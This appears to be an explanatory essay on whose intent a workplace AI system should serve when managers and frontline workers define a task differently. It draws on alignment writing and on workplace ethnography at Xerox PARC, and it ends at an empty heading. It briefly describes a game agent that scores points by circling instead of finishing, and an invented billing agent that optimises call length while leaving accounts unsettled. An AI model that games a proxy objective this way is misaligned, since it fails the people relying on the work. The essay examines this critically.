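# Whose intent should an AI system serve when managers and frontline workers define the task differently?

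## The problem and its basic terms

Employers are handing parts of many jobs to AI systems, and usually a manager, or a project team that answers to one, tells the system what the job is. The people who did the work before, and who often go on working beside the system, may describe the same job quite differently and would have given the system different instructions. Whose intent the system should serve is partly a question for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want from them, and partly a much older dispute about who defines good work. The question has quickly become practical. In the Boston Consulting Group's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 leaders, managers and white-collar staff, 30% of regular AI users said their organisations had integrated AI agents into workflows, up from 13% a year earlier. An AI agent carries out a task in steps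 of its own choosing, looking things up and changing records as it goes, so it can do a lot of work on a badly described task before anyone notices.

### An invented billing desk

In an invented case, clerks at a utility take calls about bills. Their manager has an AI agent take most of these calls and wants it, above all, to close them quickly. The queue is long, customers complain about it, and every minute on the phone costs money. The clerks, who keep the calls the agent cannot handle, think the job is to settle the account so that the customer need not call again, and to notice customers who cannot pay.

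A woman rings on Monday because her bill has doubled. The agent finds the bill, correctly explains that it is based on an estimated meter reading, sends her a payment link and closes the call within three minutes. She rings again on Thursday. A clerk would have seen that the previous two bills were also estimates and booked a meter reading, since otherwise the next bill would be wrong too. The clerk would also have noticed that she asked twice when the money was due, and offered to spread the payment.

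The manager here is the *commissioner*, the person or body that orders the system, sets its objective and judges its success. The clerks are *practitioners*, frontline workers who do the task or work with the system that now does it. Practitioners need not be junior; hospital doctors are practitioners when an administrator buys the software. A *principal*, a term from law and economics, is a person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The utility is a principal of the billing agent, and the manager speaks for it. Much of the dispute is about whether the clerks are principals too. AI developers already refer to multiple principals. Anthropic names three kinds for its Claude models: itself, the operators who build on the models, and the end users. In that scheme the utility would be an operator and the woman on the phone a user. A clerk who typed requests to the agent would also be a user,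 but one who only picked up the calls the agent left unresolved would be none of the three.

The *specification* is everything that sets what the system should do and how people will judge it. It includes the manager's written instructions, the rules on refunds, the old calls that somebody labelled good or bad, the scores that training rewards, the tests before launch, and the agent's permissions, which are easy to overlook. If an agent can't book a meter reading, for example, it is in effect instructed not to settle estimated bills, even though nobody wrote that instruction.

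Call length is a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for a goal. People at the utility want good service at a tolerable cost, but the phone system counts minutes. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. It scored heavily by going round in circles and never finished the race. He adds that even a proxy that is almost right may be disastrous when fully optimised. The woman's second call is a mild example of the same problem, a *specification failure*, in which a system does what its specification prescribes and so misses the purpose of the task. Misreading the bill would have been an ordinary error, but on Monday's call the agent met every standard the manager had given it.

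That definition is hard to apply here because the manager and the clerks disagree about the purpose of the task. If the manager wanted fewer people to ring back, the agent failed her. If she had accepted some repeat calls in exchange for a short queue, the agent gave her what she wanted, and only the clerks would call the result a failure. Nobody can identify a specification failure without first choosing whose account of the purpose to use as the standard.

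### Whose intent?

A natural answer is that the agent should do what people mean, not what they literally ask for, an aim called intent alignment. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns motives, not competence. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. The assistant still counts as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants, even though it was mistaken about what that was (philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "what H wants").

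So the billing agent could be fully aligned with the manager while rushing callers she would have wanted it to help. Correcting its understanding of what she wants would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Christiano does expect an aligned system to ask when it is in doubt, weighing how important the matter is, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. But asking is of limited help at the billing desk, because the agent would ask the manager, who has not taken a billing call in years.

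The definition also treats H as a single party. If H is the manager, an agent that is trying to shorten calls because she wants them shorter is aligned, but if H is a clerk, the same agent, behaving identically, is not. H could instead be the utility as a whole, but what the utility wants is determined by the people who speak for it, and they disagree. Christiano was aware of the difficulty. He set aside the problem of working out which thing is right, and he thought the phrase "what H wants" was even more problematic than "trying".

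Much of the field has made the same simplification. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes a tendency in alignment research to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of one human operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and well-being of other people. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives a partial answer. It assigns each instruction an authority level, and the higher authority prevails in a conflict. This settles which instruction the model follows, but the utility must still decide who may write the instructions at its own level.

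### What each of them might want

Even for one person, "what H wants" can mean several things. Gabriel distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences and interests, mostly for the case of one person and one agent. Applying these distinctions to two people shows that the manager and the clerk are closer on some of the four than on others.

The manager's *instruction* is to close billing calls quickly, and an agent that took it literally might hang up on callers, since that is the quickest way to close a call. Gabriel illustrates such literalism with King Midas, who got precisely what he asked for. The clerks' instruction is to settle every account, and an agent that took this literally might keep a caller on the line for forty minutes over a few pennies. Neither the manager nor the clerks would want the agent to obey so literally.

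An agent that followed *intentions* would do what the speaker meant. The manager meant brisk, polite calls that end with an answer, not hanging up on people. An agent that understood this would behave decently on Monday but still not book the meter reading, because she had not thought about repeat calls. The clerk's intention extends beyond the call to next month's bill. Gabriel warns that a person can express an intention clearly and still be misinformed, as the manager is if she thinks a closed call means a settled account.

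*Preferences* are harder, partly because there are two ways to identify them. Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from behaviour. The manager opens the call-length chart every morning and has never asked for a count of repeat calls, so it is easy to infer that she cares more about call length. The clerks' behaviour is more misleading, because they have worked for years under a call-length target and they too cut people short on busy afternoons. Gabriel cites the known difficulty that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may come to want less. A system trained on the clerks' old calls could learn the manager's target as if it were the clerks' own preference.

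Informed preferences are what a person would want if rational and fully informed. If the manager had listened to Thursday's call, she might want accounts settled. The clerk might want the simple calls kept short if she had watched the queue at noon. Information could lead them to agree, but it need not, since, as Gabriel notes, following Hume, full information is compatible with any goal.

*Interests* are what is good for a person, whatever that person asks for. The manager's may include a promotion that depends on this year's costs, and the clerk's include a wage, her health and some sense of being good at her work. Her account of the task is about customers, while her interest may lie in there being enough difficult calls to keep her employed. Someone could therefore accept that we should listen to practitioners about what the work requires without accepting that we should serve their interests,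 or the reverse. Gabriel finds even interests insufficient, because somebody must still weigh the claims of different people, and he moves on to moral values and the question of who has the right to choose them. The woman who rang on Monday also has a claim, though she is neither commissioner nor practitioner.

### Three kinds of gap

The same quarrel between manager and clerks can have quite different causes, and it helps to separate three of them.

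Suppose first that the manager would be dismayed to learn about Thursday's call. She too wants accounts settled, but her dashboard counts a call as resolved when it ends, and nobody has told her that estimated bills come back. In a *knowledge gap* like this, both groups want the same result, but the commissioner does not know what it takes to produce it. The remedy is *elicitation*, meaning any method of finding out what people know, do and want, so that the specification can include it. This may be slow, since a good clerk has never put some of what she knows into words. But nobody has to give anything up. Once the manager understands, she will change the specification herself, and it will matter much less whose intent the agent serves.

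Now suppose the manager knows all this, having read the clerks' report on repeat calls and accepted its figures. She still prefers short calls, because people who give up after half an hour in the queue are customers too, and some of them cannot pay either. The clerks have seen the queue figures and think one household sliding into debt is worse than a good deal of waiting. This is a *priority gap*, in which both sides know the relevant outcomes but weigh them differently. Another round of interviews would only record the disagreement in more detail. The utility needs a decision about the weights, with reasons, from someone both sides accept as entitled to make it. That person may well be the manager, and she may well be right to prefer short calls.

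In a *conflict of interests*, one group gains from a definition of the task at the other's expense. For example, a manager's bonus might depend on keeping the AI agent's average call short, while customers who call back are sent to the clerks. These customers are angrier than before, so the clerks' calls grow longer and their ratings fall. Every call the agent ends too early then improves the manager's figures and worsens the clerks'. Resolving the conflict requires changing who decides or who gains, through means such as a different bonus, a negotiated agreement, or a rule that binds both parties. Giving the manager more information will not resolve it, because she may already have that information or have good reason not to look. She also should not be left to weigh the interests herself, because her own bonus is at stake.

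Managers and workers may define a task differently because of ignorance, different priorities or conflicting interests, and these causes can look alike from outside. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) studied "manager clone agents", AI systems that stand in for a manager in dealings with staff. It found that a routine exchange the manager would gladly hand to a machine may be, for the worker, one of the occasions on which the two come to know and trust each other. A manager who hands over the weekly check-in might not know what it does for her team. She might know, but value her afternoon more. Or she might be saving her own time at the expense of her team's goodwill. The study's participants proposed a protected right to ask for human-only interaction, because not all workers feel able to refuse the agent. Such a right addresses unequal power, but it is a clumsy remedy when the manager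 simply doesn't know what the check-in does for her team.

A rough test is to imagine that the commissioner learns everything the practitioners know. If she then changes the specification, the disagreement came from a knowledge gap. If she keeps it, and would do so even with nothing of her own at stake, the two groups have different priorities. If she keeps it only because her bonus depends on it, their interests conflict. Real disputes will often combine these causes, but a wrong diagnosis can do harm. For example, a workshop to collect the clerks' know-how is a sensible response to a knowledge gap, but it helps the utility against the clerks if the utility means to use that know-how to dismiss them.

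### What people at different levels report

Surveys of AI at work do not record how respondents define their tasks, so they cannot measure these gaps directly. They do show that people at different levels of a company give different accounts of the same technology. *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst, Puntoni and Tambe, 2025) reports a summer 2025 survey of 801 senior decision-makers at large US companies, conducted for the Wharton School and the consultancy GBK Collective. Of those ranked vice president or higher, 45% reported a significantly positive return on their company's investment in generative AI, compared with 27% of managers and directors. Managers and directors were twice as likely to say it was too early to tell (16% against 8%). The senior group was more likely to describe their own organisation's pace of adoption as "much quicker" (56% against 28%).

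Korst and colleagues call the middle managers "more realistic" because they see more of AI's day-to-day impact. That is plausible, but the survey did not independently measure returns, and respondents were reporting an impression formed from conversations with colleagues and senior leadership. In a later article, *Managers and Executives Disagree on AI—and It's Costing Companies*, Korst, Puntoni and Tambe (2026) attribute the divide to differences in role, time horizon and experience of AI's current limitations. The difference in experience would make it a knowledge gap, while the difference in time horizon would make it closer to a priority gap. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Your AI Investment Isn't Paying Off Yet. Here's Why* (2026), already overworked middle managers have to rethink workflows, retrain their teams and run pilots before any of the promised savings appear, which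 suggests a possible conflict as well.

The Wharton sample contains no frontline staff. Other surveys from 2026 do, and they show AI use and its reported benefits continuing to fall below manager level. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* found that 51% of leaders in the United States used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of individual contributors. Leaders were also more likely than individual contributors to call its effect on productivity extremely positive (21% against 13%). Among the regular users in BCG's survey, 60% of leaders, 52% of managers and 42% of frontline employees reported saving at least a full workday each week. These reports may all be accurate, since leaders do different work and AI may suit it better. But BCG also found that only 28% of frontline employees saw strong alignment between what leaders say about AI and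 what the organisation does, which is harder to explain in that way.

Executives and employees expect AI to change employment in opposite directions. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment at theirs by 0.5%.

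## How work is done and how it is described

Surveys like these compare beliefs about a technology. Checking whether a job description matches the job requires watching people work. Some of the best-known observations of this kind took place at Xerox, the American photocopier company. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, anthropologists worked beside computer scientists at its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and they repeatedly met competent people whose working day was very different from the official account of it.

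### An invoice with a page missing

Around 1980, designers of office systems assumed that clerical work meant carrying out prescribed steps. Lucy Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, traced the idea to Frederick Taylor, who argued in 1911 that planning work should be separated from doing it. In the summer of 1979, she taped conversations in an accounting office that paid a large corporation's suppliers. The official procedure had seven steps. In outline, the office filed its copy of a purchase order, the receiving department reported which goods had arrived, and the supplier sent an invoice. A clerk matched the three documents, checked prices, quantities and tax, and filed everything once the office had paid.

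In Suchman's transcript, a clerk, K, and a supervisor, R, deal with an overdue invoice for two items of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing. All eight items had arrived, but the files recorded payment for only two others, and the supplier said the overdue invoice was the last. Apparently, no one had charged the office for the remaining four. While R searched the folder of past payments, K reread the papers they already had and noticed that one paid invoice was only a second page. The tax on it was too high for the one item listed there. Page one must have covered the four missing items, so the office had already paid for them. R told K to call the supplier and offer to pay the overdue bill in exchange for page one.

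None of this appears in the seven steps. Yet the office could now pay, fill in the missing documents afterwards, and end with a file that looked as if someone had followed the procedure from start to finish. Suchman did not regard this as faking, because the staff wanted to pay what the company owed and leave a record that a stranger could check, and the procedure described that result. But anyone who later reads such files to learn how the office works, or uses them to train a system, will find an orderly sequence of steps with no record of the search.

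Suchman warned that a system designed around the steps would leave the detective work to the clerk, who would have to finish it before having anything usable to enter. She also thought full automation was neither possible nor desirable, but she was judging the offices and computers of 1983. Today, an AI agent with access to the folder and a telephone might well find the missing page. Someone would still have to tell it, or it would have to infer, that reconstructing an order's history is part of paying a bill, and it would need permission to bargain with the supplier.

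### Plans and maps

Two years later Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, extended the argument from office procedures to plans of every kind. The thesis became a book in 1987, and Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls the book a landmark among principled challenges to the assumptions of AI and cognitive science. Suchman's book opens by comparing two navigators. The European charts a course and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, a group of islands in the Pacific, sets off towards an objective and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he cannot describe his course. AI researchers at the time modelled all purposeful action on the European's method. Suchman thought that the European also had to respond to the conditions he met at sea, whatever his chart showed.

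Suchman describes a plan as something people use while acting, much as a traveller uses a map. The mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be there to see it. She borrows another example, a shopping list, from philosophy. The list records what the shopper should end up with, but it can leave out which aisle to try first or how to choose between two brands of butter, as long as the person using it knows how to shop.

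Suchman's main case was a large photocopier with a computerised "expert" that guided its users. The computer displayed an instruction, waited for an action it could detect, such as the closing of a cover, and then displayed the next one. Its designers had treated the detectable action as evidence that the user had understood everything on the screen. If the user made a mistake that the computer could not detect, the next display appeared anyway and seemed to confirm the mistake. In *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Stewart Brand describes one of Suchman's copier films, in which Ronald Kaplan, a distinguished computational linguist, and Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, struggled for over an hour and a half and failed to copy an article. When a PARC manager showed the film at headquarters, an angry executive asked whether PARC had found the two men on the loading dock.

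In a passage that Kjeld Schmidt quotes, Suchman and her colleague Eleanor Wynn wrote that they wanted to draw attention to the work of applying a procedure to an actual task, which the procedure itself leaves out. They denied that they were attacking procedures. Some procedures also need to be followed strictly. A theatre nurse who treats the swab count as a rough guide risks leaving a swab in a patient.

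### The copier technicians

Julian Orr joined PARC to provide technical support, then began studying the technicians who repaired Xerox machines on customers' premises. His main account is *Talking about Machines* (Orr, 2016), first published in 1996. The technicians belonged to regional teams but usually worked alone, mostly on the 1075 copier. Orr had military technical training and took Xerox's three-week course on the machine before following them into the field.

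*Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992) reports Xerox's official position that a technician needed only to be able to read and to use hand tools, and that the service manual would direct everything else. Brand reports that Xerox adopted this kind of manual when the supply of military-trained technicians dried up after the Vietnam War and it hoped to manage with less skilled people. *Semantics of Procedures* (Moran, Russell and colleagues, 1988), a PARC study on which Orr also worked, examined the "fault isolation procedures" at the core of the manual. Each was a decision tree in which the technician made a test and, depending on the result, made another test, replaced a part or turned to another tree. The manual's writers assumed that only one thing was wrong at a time, and they gave no reasons for the order of the tests.

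Experienced technicians did not use the trees that way. They often scanned the end points to see which faults were possible and tested for those, or they ignored the trees and reasoned from the wiring diagrams. Relying on the procedures marked a person as a novice. When a fault made no sense, they consulted each other, largely by telling stories.

Brand reproduces a story that Orr recorded about the Xerox 1075 copier. The machine had four dicorotrons, parts that managed the electrical fields that made the copy. Xerox had fitted it with a new circuit board that no longer burned out when a dicorotron failed. Instead, the machine crashed and showed error code E053. The manual's instructions for E053 were to replace certain other components, so a technician could spend hours swapping parts while the machine kept crashing. The storyteller and a colleague had spent four hours on the problem. They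 eventually discovered that if they ran the copier to failure often enough, a second code, F066, sometimes also appeared, and the instructions for that code led to the dicorotrons. Everyone who heard the story then knew what to look for.

The engineers who wrote the manual could hardly have included this, since the trouble began with a later improvement. Moran and colleagues thought the problem was general, because nobody can foresee all the conditions under which a machine with many interacting parts may fail, so no set of instructions can be complete. They also tried to improve the existing trees by putting them on a computer and attaching an explanation to each step, but had little success. Most of the designers' reasons had been lost by the time the manual was written, and they were hard to recover. Anyone who gives an AI agent a company's manuals and expects it to work out what the rules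 were for will face the same difficulty.

The technicians and the company disagreed about what the job was, as well as how to do it. Orr (2000), in *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society*, writes that the company saw the job as the rote repair of identical broken machines. Orr thought the technicians were looking after a relationship between the machine, its users and themselves. In one of their stories, a copier suddenly began to make very faint copies, and the technician could find nothing wrong with it. The fault disappeared when he finally changed the toner. A user then mentioned that he had refilled the old toner bottle with toner for a different model, in which all the electrical charges were reversed. The technicians had a saying for such cases: "Don't fix the machine, fix the customer." Xerox recorded calls closed and parts used, and those counts would not show that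 a technician had done this.

Xerox's managers also had few chances to find out they were wrong. One technician said he never wrote notes in his manual, because an inspector might take them as a sign of non-standard service. He kept a separate cheat sheet for the actual repairs. An inspector who looked at the clean manual would conclude that it was enough.

### Imagined work and working to rule

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel popularized two terms from ergonomics. *Work as imagined* is the task as planners and managers picture it, and *work as done* is the task as practitioners carry it out. He considers differences between the two normal, and holds that the answer is never simply to make practitioners work the way managers imagined. That is too strong as a general rule. If technicians skip an electrical safety check because it takes ten minutes, their manager should probably insist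 on the check.

Frontline workers, like managers, can also describe work as more orderly than it is. *Working with "Constant Interruption"* (Rouncefield, Viller and colleagues, 1995) describes a manager and three secretaries who booked rooms and conferences at a training centre. The staff could recount an orderly procedure, from the first enquiry through a series of forms to the confirmed booking. In practice they rarely got through it without interruption, and they relied on local knowledge, some of it scribbled on the forms and some not in any files. No one was hiding anything, and the manager and secretaries both wanted computers to take over the copying from form to form so that they could spend more time with customers. But a designer who had only asked them to describe a booking would have heard the orderly version, which is one reason field observation later became a design tool.

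Workers have long used the gap between how work is described and how it is done to put pressure on employers. In a *work-to-rule*, staff keep working but do only what the rules require, which slows the organisation drastically because its normal pace depends on them working differently. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes Paris taxi drivers who protested by all following the traffic code to the letter at the same time, bringing traffic in the city centre to a halt.

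Working to rule can disrupt a service in different ways. The rules might require forty checks on every bus before it leaves the depot when the timetable allows time for only twenty. These rules conflict with the timetable, and management has left the drivers to resolve the conflict quietly every morning. A rulebook can also omit part of the work. If no rule requires a nurse to tell the next shift that a patient seems frightened, a nurse who works to rule goes home without mentioning it. A work-to-rule shows that the existing rules alone do not produce the existing service. It does not prove that nobody could write a better rulebook, because protesters also choose the most obstructive reading the rules allow.

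Adding rules helps only up to a point, because somebody has to judge whether a rule fits the case, and a further rule about when to apply it would need the same judgement. PARC researchers believed that Xerox had been relying on such judgement from its technicians without knowing it. The manual's last resort, when diagnosis failed, was to replace the machine. The researchers thought technicians who followed the manual would have driven customers away, though nobody tested this. The billing agent that met all its manager's standards and left the account unsettled behaved much like staff who work to rule, though not in protest. Current language models are seldom so literal. They fill gaps in their instructions with what is usual in offices generally, which may be very different from what is usual in the office where they are used.

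### What someone could write down

Asking practitioners to supply what the rules leave out may fail, because people cannot always explain what they know. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the classic statement of this problem in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise a face among thousands and cannot say how. In an earlier book, Polanyi worked out the formula cyclists follow to stay upright, steering into each fall along a curve that depends on their speed. Cyclists follow it without knowing it, and learning it does not help anyone to ride.

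Tacit knowledge of this kind is only part of what practitioners leave unsaid. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes knowledge that people merely have not stated from knowledge held in the body and knowledge held by a community. Some of these are much easier to write into a specification than others.

People leave a great deal unstated for social reasons. They keep secrets, assume the listener already knows, or do not realise that a detail matters. In the 1970s Collins followed scientists who were trying to build a new type of laser, and he found none who had succeeded from published papers alone. They needed contact with someone who had a working one. The length of one wire turned out to be critical, and builders who did not know this did not report it. The trick with code F066 was knowledge of this sort, and so is a billing clerk's knowledge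 that two estimated bills in a row will probably be followed by a third. Someone could write down any one of these details for a machine, but nobody could write down all of them because there is no limit to what a stranger might not know.

Collins thought that bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle, also posed no barrier in principle. The rider cannot use the equations, but an engineer can use them to build a machine that rides. A technician may be able to tell from a copier's noise where the paper is catching, yet be unable to describe the noise. A system might learn to detect it from enough labelled recordings. In such cases the knowledge enters the specification as examples, without anyone putting it into words.

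Cycling in traffic also requires knowing what a driver's glance means and how much pushing in other people will tolerate, which vary between cities and change over the years. Collins held that this knowledge belongs to the community, that individuals acquire it by living there, and that nobody knew how to write it down or build a machine that could acquire it. Language models have weakened his claim about machines, since they have learned many social conventions from text that nobody wrote to teach them. The conventions of a single workplace are harder to learn this way. Clerks may decide over lunch whether a customer who has already missed two instalments should get a third chance, and decide differently next winter. A manager can write down this month's answer for the agent, but to keep it current, the agent would have to keep taking part in those conversations or somebody would have to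 keep reporting them to it.

Even knowledge that people can state takes work to extract. In the 1990s Xerox built a database in which technicians could record tips for each other. Orr found that it worked well for looking up tips but less well for sharing them, because the contributor had to draw a general point from an experience, write it down and send it to reviewers. Neither the designers nor the technicians who helped them had foreseen this difficulty. Researchers have since begun to use language models to draw tacit knowledge out of experts.

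Early AI projects had the same problem. PARC spent several years on an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, to help technicians diagnose faults. When its developers showed it to some technicians in 1991, they called it ingenious but of little use, because it covered only the common faults that everyone could already fix. Another expert system went out on laptops in 1993, and Orr knew of only one real fault that it had ever solved. Even a much better program would have lacked the same facts if it had been given only what Xerox had officially written down. *Formal modeling for work systems design* (Clancey, Jordan and colleagues, 1993) proposed using AI to model how work actually got done, while others were trying to automate a process and remove the people. The model would include what colleagues know about one another, which affects who gets which job and who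 works with whom. Members of the group later built Brahms, a program that simulates a workplace's interruptions, conversations and waiting as well as its official tasks.

### Making work visible

Work can also go unrecorded when the people who do it could describe it well. K could have explained the search for the missing page to anyone who asked. In their 1999 article *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss used the term *invisible work* and argued that whether work is visible depends on who is looking and what they count. Employers may overlook a domestic servant altogether. Everyone on a ward can see the nurses, but much of what they do, such as calming a patient or noticing that a dose looks odd, is taken for granted.

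Star and Strauss thought that making unseen work visible could win it recognition but also expose it to surveillance. Nursing researchers in Iowa compiled a long classification of what nurses do so that hospitals would record and value it. An administrator can use the same list to time and price nurses' tasks, and perhaps to reassign them to cheaper staff.

Orr had shown that Xerox technicians solved hard problems by talking, often over breakfast. Brand writes that some managers at headquarters took this as evidence of how much paid time technicians spent chatting and suggested cutting it back to save money. A service manager in Denver drew the opposite conclusion and in 1991 helped start a project that gave technicians two-way radios. Orr and Crowfoot, who worked on the project, recorded an early worry that if the radios made the work more efficient, the company would take the gain by increasing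 the workload. The group resolved to leave any gain to the technicians, and the district forbade managers to use the radios. After six months, the technicians reported that the radios helped with diagnosis, morale and training newcomers. Headquarters wanted savings in dollars and decided that it could employ fewer technicians because they were more efficient.

As with the billing clerks' know-how, whoever commissions an account of what practitioners do can use it to learn or to cut jobs. The person who compiles the account usually has no control over how it is used.

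### Small studies and sympathetic observers

A sceptical manager could object that all this rests on a handful of small studies by people who were on the workers' side, and that description of the studies is accurate. Suchman's accounting paper analyses one episode between two people, and she called it "suggestive rather than exhaustive". In her thesis she said she was committed to the account of action that she was setting against the AI researchers' account. Rouncefield and colleagues spent four days at the training centre. Orr looked at work only from the worker's perspective, as Geiger (2008) points out in *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*, and his book begins from five vignettes of technicians in the field. The cases also tend to involve trouble, because an overdue invoice arrives after something has already gone wrong and technicians don't tell war stories about routine repairs.

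These studies cannot establish how often the official procedure is good enough. In *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, Brown and Duguid (1991) assert that actual work usually differs fundamentally from manuals and job descriptions, but they examine only one study in support, which is too little to justify "usually". A few good cases can still refute the claim that a job consists only of following the steps. They can also show how the gap between procedure and practice arises, and Suchman's transcripts let readers check her interpretation against what K and R said.

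Brand describes a trial of the tips database in France that gives better evidence that unofficial knowledge has practical value. The database's developers gave it to 40 technicians and compared them with 40 similar technicians without it. After two months, the group with the database had spent about 10% less on parts and about 10% less time on service, with no significant difference on the other measures. The trial was small and the developers were testing their own product, but they used the company's own measures, and the results did not depend on anyone's sympathy for the technicians.

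It also measured only whether repairs became cheaper and faster, which both sides already wanted. Moran and colleagues, who admired the technicians' skill, left open whether training should teach newcomers to do what experienced people do or try to change it. Practitioners can have bad habits or be devoted to a standard of service that nobody has agreed to pay for. Watching a technician can't determine whether they should spend an extra half hour teaching an office to load its paper properly, because that is a question of priorities.

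## How a manager's objective becomes an AI system's instructions

A company can leave a question like that open for years while its technicians settle it case by case. But before an AI system can do the work, someone has to define what counts as doing it well. This usually happens in several steps, and practitioners may have no part in any of them. A manager states a business goal, and analysts or engineers turn it into a problem a computer can work on. They choose the data and a measure of success, and someone labels examples as right or wrong or writes a rubric, a guide for scoring the system's output. For an agent built on a language model, someone also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to every conversation, and decides which tools the agent may use. The team then tests the system, and whoever commissioned it accepts it or sends it back.

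Leaders normally set the goal. In OpenAI's *From experiments to deployments*, a guide for companies, the first phase consists of executive alignment, governance, data access and clear goals. This makes sense because projects without leadership support tend to stall. At the invented billing desk, the manager's goal might be to cut the cost of billing calls by a fifth. If consulted, the clerks would have asked whether a second call about the same bill counts towards the cost of the first. Nobody in a meeting about goals is likely to notice that this question is missing, because everyone at the utility, including the clerks, wants cheaper calls.

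### From a good lead to a credit score

The next step is *problem formulation*. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) defines it as translating a real-world problem into a prediction task. For example, a bank that wants to lend to creditworthy people may have a model predict who will miss a payment. The outcome the model predicts is its target variable.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, note that practical guides present this step as an early conversation between the managers who set goals, the technologists who look after the data and the analysts, without the people who do the work. To see what happens in practice, one of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected details of people with poor credit who wanted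 to finance a car and sold those details to dealers as sales leads. A project manager there wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

His colleagues disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, and others asked whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they defined one as a person whom that particular dealer would finance. The task was now to match each person with the dealer most likely to finance them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, since they had little to gain by it, and the data scientists said they could not do the matching without those records.

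The team used the data it had, which included a credit score range for about a tenth of CarCorp's leads. Market research and some word of mouth in the trade suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. The team therefore defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500, and the model had to predict whether everyone else's score was above that threshold. Many of the known scores were in the 476 to 525 range, which included the threshold, and there the model did little better than chance. Two months later the company halted the project.

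Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Each substitution was reasonable given the one before, but together they changed who would benefit. Under the matching plan, someone with a score of 480 might have reached a dealer who had financed people with similar scores, but under the threshold no dealer would have heard of them. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it would also have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The team never debated which plan was fairer, and its choice depended largely on what data it had and what more data would cost.

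The practitioners here were the dealership staff who approved financing, and they could have explained why they sometimes took a chance on a low score. CarCorp had few records of whom they approved and fewer still of why. By the end, even a business analyst who had followed the project closely had trouble seeing the omission. He explained the failure by how hard it is to tell one kind of bad credit from another, which was a problem with the threshold, and no longer mentioned what dealers wanted from a lead. This was a single project that never went into use, and Passi and Barocas chose it because the reformulation was unusually visible, though they report similar dynamics in other projects.

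### Labels that radiologists came to doubt

Once a team has chosen a target, a model of this kind learns from examples labeled with the right answers, which developers call *ground truth*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* explains that developers use these data first to train the system and then to measure its accuracy. If the people who supplied the answers left something out, both the model and the test will lack it, so the model can still get an excellent score.

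Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, observed buyers who relied on such scores. For eleven months in 2019, they followed 23 managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital who were evaluating five AI tools. The tools outlined brain tumours, estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and looked for breast cancer in mammograms and ultrasound images. The managers judged them mainly by the AUC, which measures how reliably a model ranks cases with a condition above cases without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The bone-age tool had a reported score of 0.989. The managers also checked who had supplied the labels, and they trusted experienced specialists more than novices.

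Then they tried the tools on the hospital's own images, and all five disappointed them. The tumour tool included half the scalp in one of its outlines. Looking for an explanation, the managers learned that the experts who labelled mammograms for one tool had seen only the current image, because its developers wanted an even comparison between human and machine. Radiologists always look at a patient's earlier images and regard failing to do so as malpractice. (Elsewhere the article gives biopsy results as that tool's ground truth, so the shortcut may have affected only the human readings in the comparison.)

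The labels that the hospital's own experts had made for the trials were little better. Neuroradiologists had several standards for drawing the edge of a tumour, which produced different outlines. One manager admitted that she did not know how well she and her colleagues judged bone age, or whether their opinions were a good way to test a machine. In daily practice, radiologists cope with this uncertainty by comparing images, ordering other scans and considering the patient's history. Lebovitz and colleagues call these practices "know-how" and the radiologist's final written conclusion "know-what", which was all that the labels contained.

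These managers knew the work well, and most still practised radiology daily or weekly. They had started with the AUC because their profession had used it for decades to judge equipment. An evaluation may therefore not reflect what practitioners know, even when a practitioner commissions it. Their experience probably did help these managers recognise what was missing once the trials gave them a reason to look.

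Some tools could be useful despite their doubtful labels, and the department took three of the five forward. Its existing method of measuring tumours was so poor that a tool with some errors might still be an improvement. For chest X-rays, managers would tolerate false alarms as long as the tool did not miss urgent cases, since radiologists would still make the diagnosis. Managers had also changed the label for an enlarged heart from abnormal to normal. This seemingly technical correction altered how many cases went to the front of the queue, and so helped decide which patients would wait.

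### What language models changed

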